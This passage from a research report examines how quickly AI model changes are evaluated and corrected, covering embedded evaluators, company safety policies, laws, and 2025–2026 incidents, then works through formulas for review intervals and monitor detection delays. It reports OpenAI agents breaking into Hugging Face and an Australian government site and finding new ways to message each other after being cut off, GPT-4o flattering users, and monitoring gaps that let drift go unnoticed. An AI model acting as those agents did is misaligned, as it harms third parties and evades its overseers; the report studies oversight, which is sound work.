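- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. This description and METR's assignment come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI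 before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but considers the program a retreat from Altman's promise.

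The publication terms allow Transluce to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not to publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company could act on a problem before customers and regulators learned of it. They might not learn of it until after release.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another concern. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

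Even with full access and independence, a six-week project is a single review, and a model on Cursor's five-hour cycle would go through about 200 versions in that time. Embedded evaluators will shorten detection time only if they stay or leave behind tests that run on every version. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds the condition that companies give the findings real weight in their decisions.

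A periodic review of whole companies takes about as long. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what METR could disclose. The public report appeared on May 19, seven weeks after the period it covered ended. METR designed the review to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases.

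### Reports on a company's own schedule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's publicly deployed models, and certain internal ones, as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication.

The two intervals can add up to a wait of almost seven months. If one Risk Report has a coverage date of January 1 and comes out on January 31, the next can come out as late as July 31, and a change made on January 2 may not appear in any Risk Report until then. By that date, an assistant updated every night would have gone through 210 versions, and a model on a five-hour cycle about 1,000. This is the longest wait the schedule allows, and a change made just before a coverage date could appear within days. Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document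 describing a model's tests and safeguards, when it releases a new model.

The policy gives outside reviewers a Risk Report within a week of its submission to Anthropic's board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it, so their comments can come up to 37 days after submission. Anthropic must arrange such a review only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and has a public version that leaves out information a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, can also request a review.

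In practice, reviews may take longer. NDTV reported in mid-October that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was still reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It's unclear when SecureBio received the chapter, so this is weak evidence of delay, but it shows that the review of a single chapter can still be unfinished more than a month after publication.

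About once a year, Anthropic will also hire a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the 134 days between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so a review of that period would have to compare the company's conduct with five versions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe risks from biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and from AI self-improvement. Under it, OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model launch. This avoids a seven-month wait for a newly launched model but sets no date for reassessing models already in use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework and had paused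 its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described work on safeguards at every stage of training, which would move some checks to well before launch.

### Deadlines set by law

Legislators have also begun to set deadlines. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which requires a safety report before a model goes on the market. It also requires them to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

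California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

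The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, and the European code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm. But these periods start only when the company learns of the incident, so they never begin if nobody notices that an update has weakened a model's refusals. Even after the company reports an incident, the model still needs to be repaired.

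The table brings the main reviews together, from the quickest to the slowest.

| Review | Who carries it out | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of Composer | Cursor | Every checkpoint, in under 5 hours |
| Reports under the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | With each new model launch |
| Analysis of an internal model that poses much greater risk | Anthropic | Within 30 days of finding the risk |
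| Comments on a Risk Report, where the policy requires them | Outside reviewers | Within 30 days of receipt |
| Review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce | 6 weeks |
| Study of attempts to undermine control | Apollo Research | 4 months |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed | METR | "The last few months" |
| Risk Report | Anthropic | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Updated safety report under the EU code | Developer | At least every 6 months for the most capable models |
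| Review of compliance with Anthropic's policy | Third party | About once a year |
| Review of a safety framework under SB 53 | Developer | At least once a year |
| Audit under Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Once a year from 2028 |

### How often new models appear

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and Opus 5.5 on September 22, 60 days later. At that pace, three new versions could appear between two Risk Reports published six months apart, and two could appear during a four-month study.

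OpenAI's releases have come closer together. ConductAtlas's copy of the company's list of safety documents shows six entries for GPT-5 and its successors between the original GPT-5 system card in August 2025 and the GPT-5.3-Codex system card in February 2026, an average gap of about 26 days between documents. Some of these documents cover specialized coding models that customers used alongside the general ones, so OpenAI did not replace its main model that often. Still, a six-week outside evaluation takes longer than the average gap, and its results may describe a model OpenAI has already replaced.

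A review of an older version is still partly useful after an update. If the evaluators find a flaw in how a company trains or tests its models, it probably affects later versions too. This is a good reason for Transluce to study OpenAI's tests and not only one model. A measured attack success rate goes out of date faster, because a single update can change it.

### Which changes require a new review

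Capability and compute are the usual triggers for a review outside the regular schedule, so small updates to a model's behavior might not get one. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires a separate analysis when the company publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It also requires one when the company discovers that an internal model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model already analyzed.

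Comparing new versions with models already analyzed is sensible because small gains in capability add up until they trigger a review. If Anthropic compared each version only with the one before it, a long series of small gains might never trigger one. But for a public model, this protection covers only capability. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning removed most of a Qwen model's refusals without making it more capable. An update with the same effect on a public Claude model would not meet the first condition, and the second applies only to internal models that pose much greater risk.

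OpenAI's framework appears to have a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 version, explains that the company's required responses begin when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. Cybersecurity was the only category in which reaching a level triggered safeguards against misalignment. Becoming more flattering or less willing to ask permission does not move a model to a higher capability level.

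Compute thresholds are even less sensitive to changes in behavior. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Guo and colleagues' 25 training steps used millions of times less computing power than that.

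Triggers tied to elapsed time or to behavior could close some of the gap. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The second condition would eventually prompt an evaluation even if every update were small, but an assistant updated nightly would have gone through about 90 versions by then. The European code also covers a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. If further training materially changes these and undermines the developer's case that the model is safe, the developer must revise its safety report. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the revision before users receive the new version.

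The worry is therefore justified for the triggers in the two company policies, but small updates don't necessarily escape every check. OpenAI's published safety documents include one about a change in behavior, an addendum to the GPT-5 system card titled "Sensitive conversations". Anthropic's policy also calls for protections outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. These could still stop help with a biological weapon after an update had damaged the model's own refusals. They would be less useful against an agent that sends money without asking, since the request itself doesn't look dangerous.

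Capability triggers can be hard to apply even to the changes they are meant to catch. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The policy requires outside review only once Anthropic itself reaches that conclusion. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the company and its reviewers could disagree in good faith, which would delay the review.

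Persistent memory fits none of these triggers well. When an assistant saves a note that it should stop asking for confirmation, its developer hasn't released a model or used any training compute. The European code's reference to propensities could cover a new memory feature, but is unlikely to cover a single user's notes. A trigger based on behavior also requires the developer to measure that behavior, with at least a quick test, to learn whether an update needs a longer review.

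## How quickly were harmful live changes caught and reversed?

Companies have stopped obvious harmful changes within hours or days. Subtler faults have lasted about six weeks, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to learn that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Most of these timelines come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is the most informative about why testing failed.

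### Why GPT-4o passed its tests

OpenAI took four to five days to remove the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The problem started in training. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

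In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The later account adds that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before a release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, conversation and personality. Experts also talked to it, in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one.

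None of these checks measured flattery specifically. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In the A/B test, OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which of two answers users preferred. Training had rewarded the same kind of approval, so a more flattering model could do well in both training and the test, and a larger trial might only have made the company more confident.

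Only the expert testers gave a warning, and it was vague. Some disliked the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI overruled their doubts and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The good test results did not resolve those doubts, because the tests did not cover what bothered the testers.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It began adding flattery tests to its release process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Most of these measures are meant to stop a bad update before release, but announcements could also speed up detection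 afterward, since users who know about an update can connect it with odd behavior.

Four to five days is quick compared with a quarterly review, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not say how many of them received harmful advice.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. It misbehaved badly twice in 2025, and both times xAI blamed changes to Grok's instructions rather than to its weights.

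According to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours, though xAI did not explain the behavior until late the next day. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

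The second failure came less than two months later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back outdated instructions. These instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks, sometimes unprompted.

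xAI noticed the next morning and temporarily disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update. To find the cause, it ran experiments that included removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. Disabling the chatbot let xAI end the harm before it had finished the repair, an option that is much more costly for a company whose customers depend on the system for their work.

The problem may have lasted longer than 16 hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed, the harmful period began one to four days earlier than xAI's account implies.

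The two incidents also show how easily a change can get past review. In May, someone bypassed the review of prompt edits. In July, the instructions came from an update to other code, which a stricter review of prompt edits might not have covered.

### Faults that look like ordinary variation

Anthropic took much longer to correct three faults in 2025, because at first their effects looked like the usual mix of good and bad answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the faults to bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. The models' values had not changed, but the case shows how hard it can be to notice a small decline in a widely used system.

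The first bug, on August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Users began complaining that month, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish their complaints from normal variation. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests increased the share affected, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on August 31. Anthropic began investigating in late August and deployed a fix on September 4, which did not reach every platform until September 18. Two other bugs, which began on August 25 and 26, added to the confusion by causing different symptoms on different platforms.

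Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules protect users, but they also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A company may therefore have evidence of a fault that it cannot freely examine.

A similar episode in 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default so it would respond faster. On March 26, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages, which made its code worse.

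The table breaks down the correction times for the changes with enough published detail. Each total runs from the change until the company had reversed it or, for Grok, disabled the chatbot.

| Change | Detection | Decision, repair and rollout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flattery | About 3 days | Prompt changed within hours, rollback over the next 2 days | 4 to 5 days |
| Grok, July 2025 | Overnight | Chatbot disabled later that day, repaired afterward | 16 hours |
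| Claude, requests sent to wrong servers | Until late August | Fix on September 4, rollout until September 18 | 44 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Complaints soon after the change | Most of the total | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | More than a week to find and confirm the cause | The remaining days | 15 days |
| Claude Code, shorter messages | Up to 4 days | Immediate once a test showed the decline | 4 days |

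The slowest step in catching and reversing a harmful change differed from case to case. Users complained quickly when Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning level, so better monitoring would have saved little time. The company first tried making the setting easier to find and change, but most users kept the default, and Anthropic eventually reversed its decision. For the misdirected requests, rolling out the fix alone took two weeks, compared with one day for GPT-4o's rollback.

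Anthropic tested the limit on message length for several weeks before release and found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Running the original tests on every version would not have caught the drop.

Outsiders can sometimes measure a change that the company's own tests miss. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first toward editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it describes largely the same symptoms. Her method requires detailed records of past sessions, which most chatbot users don't keep.

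### Misbehavior that no user sees

OpenAI took longer to notice two break-ins by its agents in 2026 than it had taken to notice the flattery. The break-ins involved internal models, not updates to a public product, and nobody has shown that the models' values had changed beforehand. The incidents therefore show how long misbehavior can go unnoticed, which is only the first part of correction time.

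The better-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9–13, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the intrusion into the company's production systems to July 11. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs OpenAI's side from a talk the company gave at a security conference. On July 16, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected it. Three days later, OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own systems, where it found login credentials for Hugging Face. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realized that the attackers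 were its own agents, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after Hugging Face had stopped it.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to end the misbehavior. The agents had first gained indirect internet access on May 26, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI canceled the stolen credentials, deleted the agents' messages to one another and fixed the flaw they had used. Four days later, the agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI had quickly repaired the damage it could see but had not stopped the behavior that caused it.

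The Australian case took longer to detect, almost eight weeks. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The site is run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare. The agent retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. Documents that the government gave to parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* dates the discovery to August 11.

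OpenAI then waited until September 10, 84 days after the break-in, to notify the government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had since learned that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. The company emailed the warning to a public inbox, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the security flaw on September 15.

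The government had not detected the break-in either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI has since started monitoring models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's claim that this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours. Those 48 hours count only from when OpenAI discovered the break-in. It probably happened in June, according to Cybernews, and OpenAI learned of it only on September 29, so detection took about three to four months. Real-time monitoring may catch the next incident faster, but this incident doesn't show that it does.

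Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 GPUs and spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. It had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025, so some of the incidents it uncovers could be almost a year old.

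### Who is in a position to notice

People noticed conspicuous behavior within hours or days when it had a large audience. Anyone on X could see Grok praise Hitler, and millions of people could notice that ChatGPT had become oddly enthusiastic about their ideas. A small fault can take weeks to find even with millions of users. If a company normally receives 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100, a fault that adds 30 is easy to overlook. The Medicare break-in had no audience, because the agent was working inside an internal test and the website's operators did not notice it.

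A loss of refusals could fall into any of these groups. If a chatbot began giving dangerous instructions to everyone, people would probably post examples within a day. If it did so only for a rare kind of request, the few users who saw the change might be the ones who wanted the instructions. An agent's unauthorized action may show up only in logs that nobody reads.

Frequent updates can also make diagnosis harder. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the likely cause was obvious to staff when users complained in April 2025. Anthropic had to separate the effects of several overlapping changes. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a correction that took five days would span 24 checkpoints, and the company would have to find which one introduced the problem before it knew how far to roll back.

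These cases are too few to establish a typical correction time. They probably also make detection look faster than it is, because harmful changes that nobody has noticed have no published timeline.

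## How often must a changing system be checked?

People review the system only occasionally, and acting on what they find can take days. The system keeps changing between reviews and during that delay. The longest safe gap between reviews depends on how fast the system's behavior changes, how far it can change before it becomes harmful, and how long people take to act on a bad result.

### Steady drift

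Suppose a model's attack success rate rises by v percentage points a day. Let M be the safety margin, the distance from the rate at the last review to the harmful level. Reviews start every h days, and d is the number of days from the start of a review to the end of the rollout that corrects the problem. In the worst case, the rise begins just after a review. It continues for h days until the next one, and for another d days until the correction is complete. The correction comes in time if

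v(h + d) < M

If the rate starts 5 points from the harmful level and drifts toward it by 0.5 points a day, it reaches that level on day 10. If correction takes 3 days, reviews can be at most 7 days apart, and a 7-day interval leaves no time to spare.

The time needed to correct a change uses up the margin just as the time between reviews does. If correction took 10 days, it would come too late at this speed even with constant review. In 2025, Anthropic needed two weeks just to roll out its fix for misdirected requests.

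The rule also assumes that reviewers act on any rise, however small. In practice they ignore small rises, which could be due to chance. If they act only when the rate has risen by at least a points, one review may come just before it gets that far, and the next comes h days later. The condition is then

a + v(h + d) < M

With a threshold of 2 points, the 7 days in the example shrink to 3.

### Random and directed drift

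A five-hour cycle like Cursor's produces an average of 33.6 updates a week. Suppose each update shifts the attack success rate by 0.02 points. If every shift is upward, the rate rises by 0.67 points in a week. If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, most of them cancel out, and the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates. After a week, that distance is 0.02 × √33.6, or about 0.12 points.

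The difference grows with time. Directed drift covers a 5-point margin in about seven and a half weeks. For random drift, the typical distance reaches 5 points only after 62,500 updates, which would take almost 36 years.

Real drift can be partly random and partly directed. If the average shift is upward but only a tenth the size of the typical random shift, the random part is larger at first, and the directed part catches up after 100 updates, or about three weeks. The first week's results could therefore look like harmless noise even though the system is drifting in one direction. A reward that always favors the same habit, as Composer's did with clarifying questions, is a likely cause of directed drift.

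### Why the Nyquist rule transfers poorly

According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem in signal processing, regular samples capture a signal completely if they are taken at more than twice its highest frequency. By the same rule, if a model's refusals weakened and recovered in a smooth seven-day cycle, tests would have to be less than three and a half days apart to track it. Weekly tests would always fall at the same point in the cycle and show no change, an error engineers call aliasing.

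The sampling theorem only works for signals that have a highest frequency. Sudden jumps and random walks contain arbitrarily high frequencies, so it doesn't apply to them. *The Distortion-Rate Function of Sampled Wiener Processes* (2016), which studies the continuous form of a random walk, explains that its fluctuations scale with the time resolution, so sampling always leaves some error. Checking twice as often halves the distance that steady drift can cover between checks, but reduces the typical error for a random walk by only about 29%.

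The theorem also describes how to reconstruct a signal afterward, using exact samples from before and after each moment. Reviewers have only past samples, which contain random errors, and they need time to respond. In the seven-day example, tests every three days could record the cycle accurately but still reveal each dip too late for reviewers to act.

Changes to the weights are simpler to check because the weights stay the same between releases. Testing each release leaves no version unchecked, even if behavior jumps from one to the next. Persistent memory can change after every session, so it has no such fixed versions to test.

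### How many prompts a check needs

Testing every version helps only if each test is large enough to detect the change. Suppose a model used to refuse 99% of harmful requests and now refuses 97%. The number of prompts needed for each version follows from a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.97. The 1.96 sets significance at 5%, so the test will show a difference 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets power at 80%, so the test will detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. The result is roughly 765 prompts per version.

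On a five-hour cycle, that comes to about 25,700 prompts a week. A person judging one answer a minute would need almost 13 hours per version, and by then Cursor could have released two more. Even if nothing changed, between one and two of the week's tests would show a difference on average.

Smaller changes take far more prompts to detect. Telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300 prompts per version, and detecting a single shift of 0.02 points takes almost 4 million. Comparing each version only with the one before it will therefore miss directed drift. But 100 of these shifts add up to 2 points, and comparing the current version with a fixed one from 100 updates earlier will probably reveal them with 765 prompts per version.

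False alarms can overwhelm a monitoring system if its designers set the threshold badly. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that periodic human review cannot keep pace with agents whose tools and connections change between reviews. They propose automatic checks triggered by events such as a new version of the underlying model. But in their simulation of 17 agents, a common way of setting the alarm threshold flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest-risk group. A sample-size error caused these false alarms, and they eliminated it by setting the threshold with the same calculation as the live monitor.

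### When one check is not enough

A series of small tests can also reveal a change that no single one would detect. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out how long this takes for monitors that watch an AI agent. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. In their model, each look adds some evidence, and the monitor raises an alarm once it has enough. The average time to an alarm is

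detection delay = Δ × [½ + ln(1/α) / I]

where Δ is the time between looks, α is the tolerance for false alarms, and I is the amount of information each look provides about the change. The half is there because a change begins, on average, midway between two looks. Guardrails can work if

detection delay + reaction time < safety margin / drift speed

Nagaraj and Lee call this a "Nyquist condition", but it is closer to the rule for steady drift than to the sampling theorem. As in the steady-drift rule, the right side is the time the system takes to reach the limit. Here, however, one check may not be enough to detect the drift.

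In one example, a trading agent's borrowing creeps toward a limit it would reach in 20 seconds. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, each check provides 0.2 units of information, and the false-alarm tolerance is one in 1,000. Detection then takes about 3.5 seconds on average and the reaction another 0.05, so the system stops the drift well before the limit. If the monitor checks only every 30 seconds, the agent can pass the limit before the first check, and the formula gives a detection delay of more than 17 minutes.

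The longest interval that satisfies the condition is about 0.57 seconds, because the monitor must fit around 35 looks into 20 seconds to gather enough evidence. In the earlier example of weekly reviews, detection could take seven days. If each review were as uninformative as one of these looks, reviews would have to be about five hours apart. Even that might not be enough, since the formula gives an average and detection will often take longer.

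Nagaraj and Lee chose all these numbers for illustration. Their simulated delays differed from the formula's predictions by about 14%, but grew with the alarm threshold almost exactly as predicted.

### The cheapest interval

Frequent checks cost money, but a company that checks rarely makes decisions based on outdated results. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, an October working paper, weigh these costs against each other. They assume that an agent's reliability wanders at random. The variance of that movement, a measure of its spread, grows by q every week. The company checks the agent every h weeks, and each check costs c. The symbol κ (kappa) stands for the weekly loss from each unit of uncertainty about the agent's current state. The average cost per week is

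c/h + κ(P₀ + qh/2)

where P₀ is the uncertainty that remains just after a check. A longer interval reduces the first term, because the company pays for fewer checks. But uncertainty grows by qh before the next check, or by half that amount on average, so the expected loss rises. The total is lowest when a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on checks as it would add in losses:

c/h² = κq/2

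Solving for h gives the best interval:

h* = √(2c/(κq))

This simple form is valid only if checks are precise enough that their sampling error is small compared with the drift between them.

For example, if a check costs $2,000, κ is $10,000 and q is 0.1, the best interval is two weeks. If automation cuts the cost of a check to $500, the best interval falls to one week. The interval depends on the square root of the cost, so a company whose checks become 100 times cheaper should check only ten times as often. Faster drift has a stronger effect because q is a variance. If the typical weekly movement doubles, q quadruples and the best interval halves.

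The formula is better suited to ordinary quality control than to safety. It leaves out the level at which a change becomes harmful and the delay before a correction. It also assigns the same cost to an unnoticed improvement as to an unnoticed decline. A company could use it to choose an interval within the limit set by v(h + d) < M, but not to justify a longer one. If the formula gives 14 days and the safety rule allows 7, the company should check every 7 days.

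### How long a result stays useful

Zhang and Esposito did not calculate the best interval for a real system, because they knew neither the cost of each batch of evaluations nor the loss from unreliability. They did estimate how fast one deployed agent changed. The agent, Zara, conducts live video job interviews for the recruiting company micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored recordings of 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. The reviewers assessed things like delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation, so the scores measure interview quality, not the agent's values.

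The researchers combined these scores into an index and measured its movement in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual interviews differ. Apart from changes at recorded releases, the index typically moved by 0.086 a week. If the company had stopped evaluating, its uncertainty about the index would have reached 0.20 after about five weeks. The largest change Zhang and Esposito saw around any release was also 0.20, so by then the company could no longer have told whether a change that large had occurred. The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

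The index also moved in a few steps, whereas the model assumes it moves continuously. Its largest step, 0.34, came in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded release. Once the researchers allowed for that step and the releases, the remaining data were consistent with no movement. The five-week figure therefore averages over calm periods and sudden changes. A result could have been out of date within a day in late May but stayed accurate for two months at another time.

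Nobody knows what caused the late-May step. The company may have changed something without logging it, the supplier may have updated the underlying model without changing its name, or different kinds of candidates may have applied. Checks after each release would not have been enough. Zhang and Esposito suggest evaluating after every release and also at regular intervals, set according to how much movement the company's records do not explain.

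The company paid its reviewers about $3,600 every two weeks. By the formula, checking at that interval is best if misjudging the index by 0.20 costs around $10,000 a week. This is only a rough estimate of the scale of loss that would justify such a schedule, because the sampling error in these batches was not negligible and the figure leaves out the engineers' time.

Corrections were less frequent than checks. Half of the scores in a batch took more than about a week to arrive, and the company made only three relevant releases in the five months. Critical failures, such as a lost session or badly mismatched sound and picture, rose from an estimated 2.8% of interviews in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. In Zhang and Esposito's model, a check has no value if its result cannot change what the company does.

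A change of reviewers can look like a change in the agent. Two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's entire estimated improvement of 0.53. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, average scores stopped rising even though the agent was still getting better. The same can happen when a company replaces the model that judges its safety tests. The company should have the old and new judges score the same answers for a while, so that it can separate the effect of the new judge from drift in the system being tested.

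### Drift speeds from simulations

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) measured how fast agents drift in 847 simulated workflows, in which several language-model agents worked together. It rated their stability from 0 to 1 on 12 measures, including consistency and choice of tools. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and half the cases fell between 52 and 114. Stability fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400.

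These figures reflect the assumptions of Rath's simulation, not measurements of any deployed system. They are also hard to reconcile, because the two rates imply a total fall of 0.54 points over 200 interactions, but the fastest-falling of the index's four parts reportedly lost only 46% over 500. The simulation illustrates how drift could accelerate, but a company cannot use it to predict how soon its own agents will change.

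Simulated figures can still be mistaken for observations. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) cite Rath's median under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", though they mention that it comes from a simulation. They use it, along with a set of real failure cases, to support their claim that agents without adaptive controls can cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations. They propose predicting when an agent will cross the limit by extending its recent trend in a straight line, but they have not yet tested this method empirically.

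If drift accelerates, a straight-line projection predicts the crossing too late. Suppose the 0.5 points a day in the earlier example grew by the same factor as in Rath's simulation, to about 1.2 points a day. Reviews could then be at most a little over one day apart, instead of seven. Reviewers who use v(h + d) < M should therefore set v to the fastest drift they consider plausible before the correction is complete, not the average observed so far.

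### What more frequent checks cannot fix

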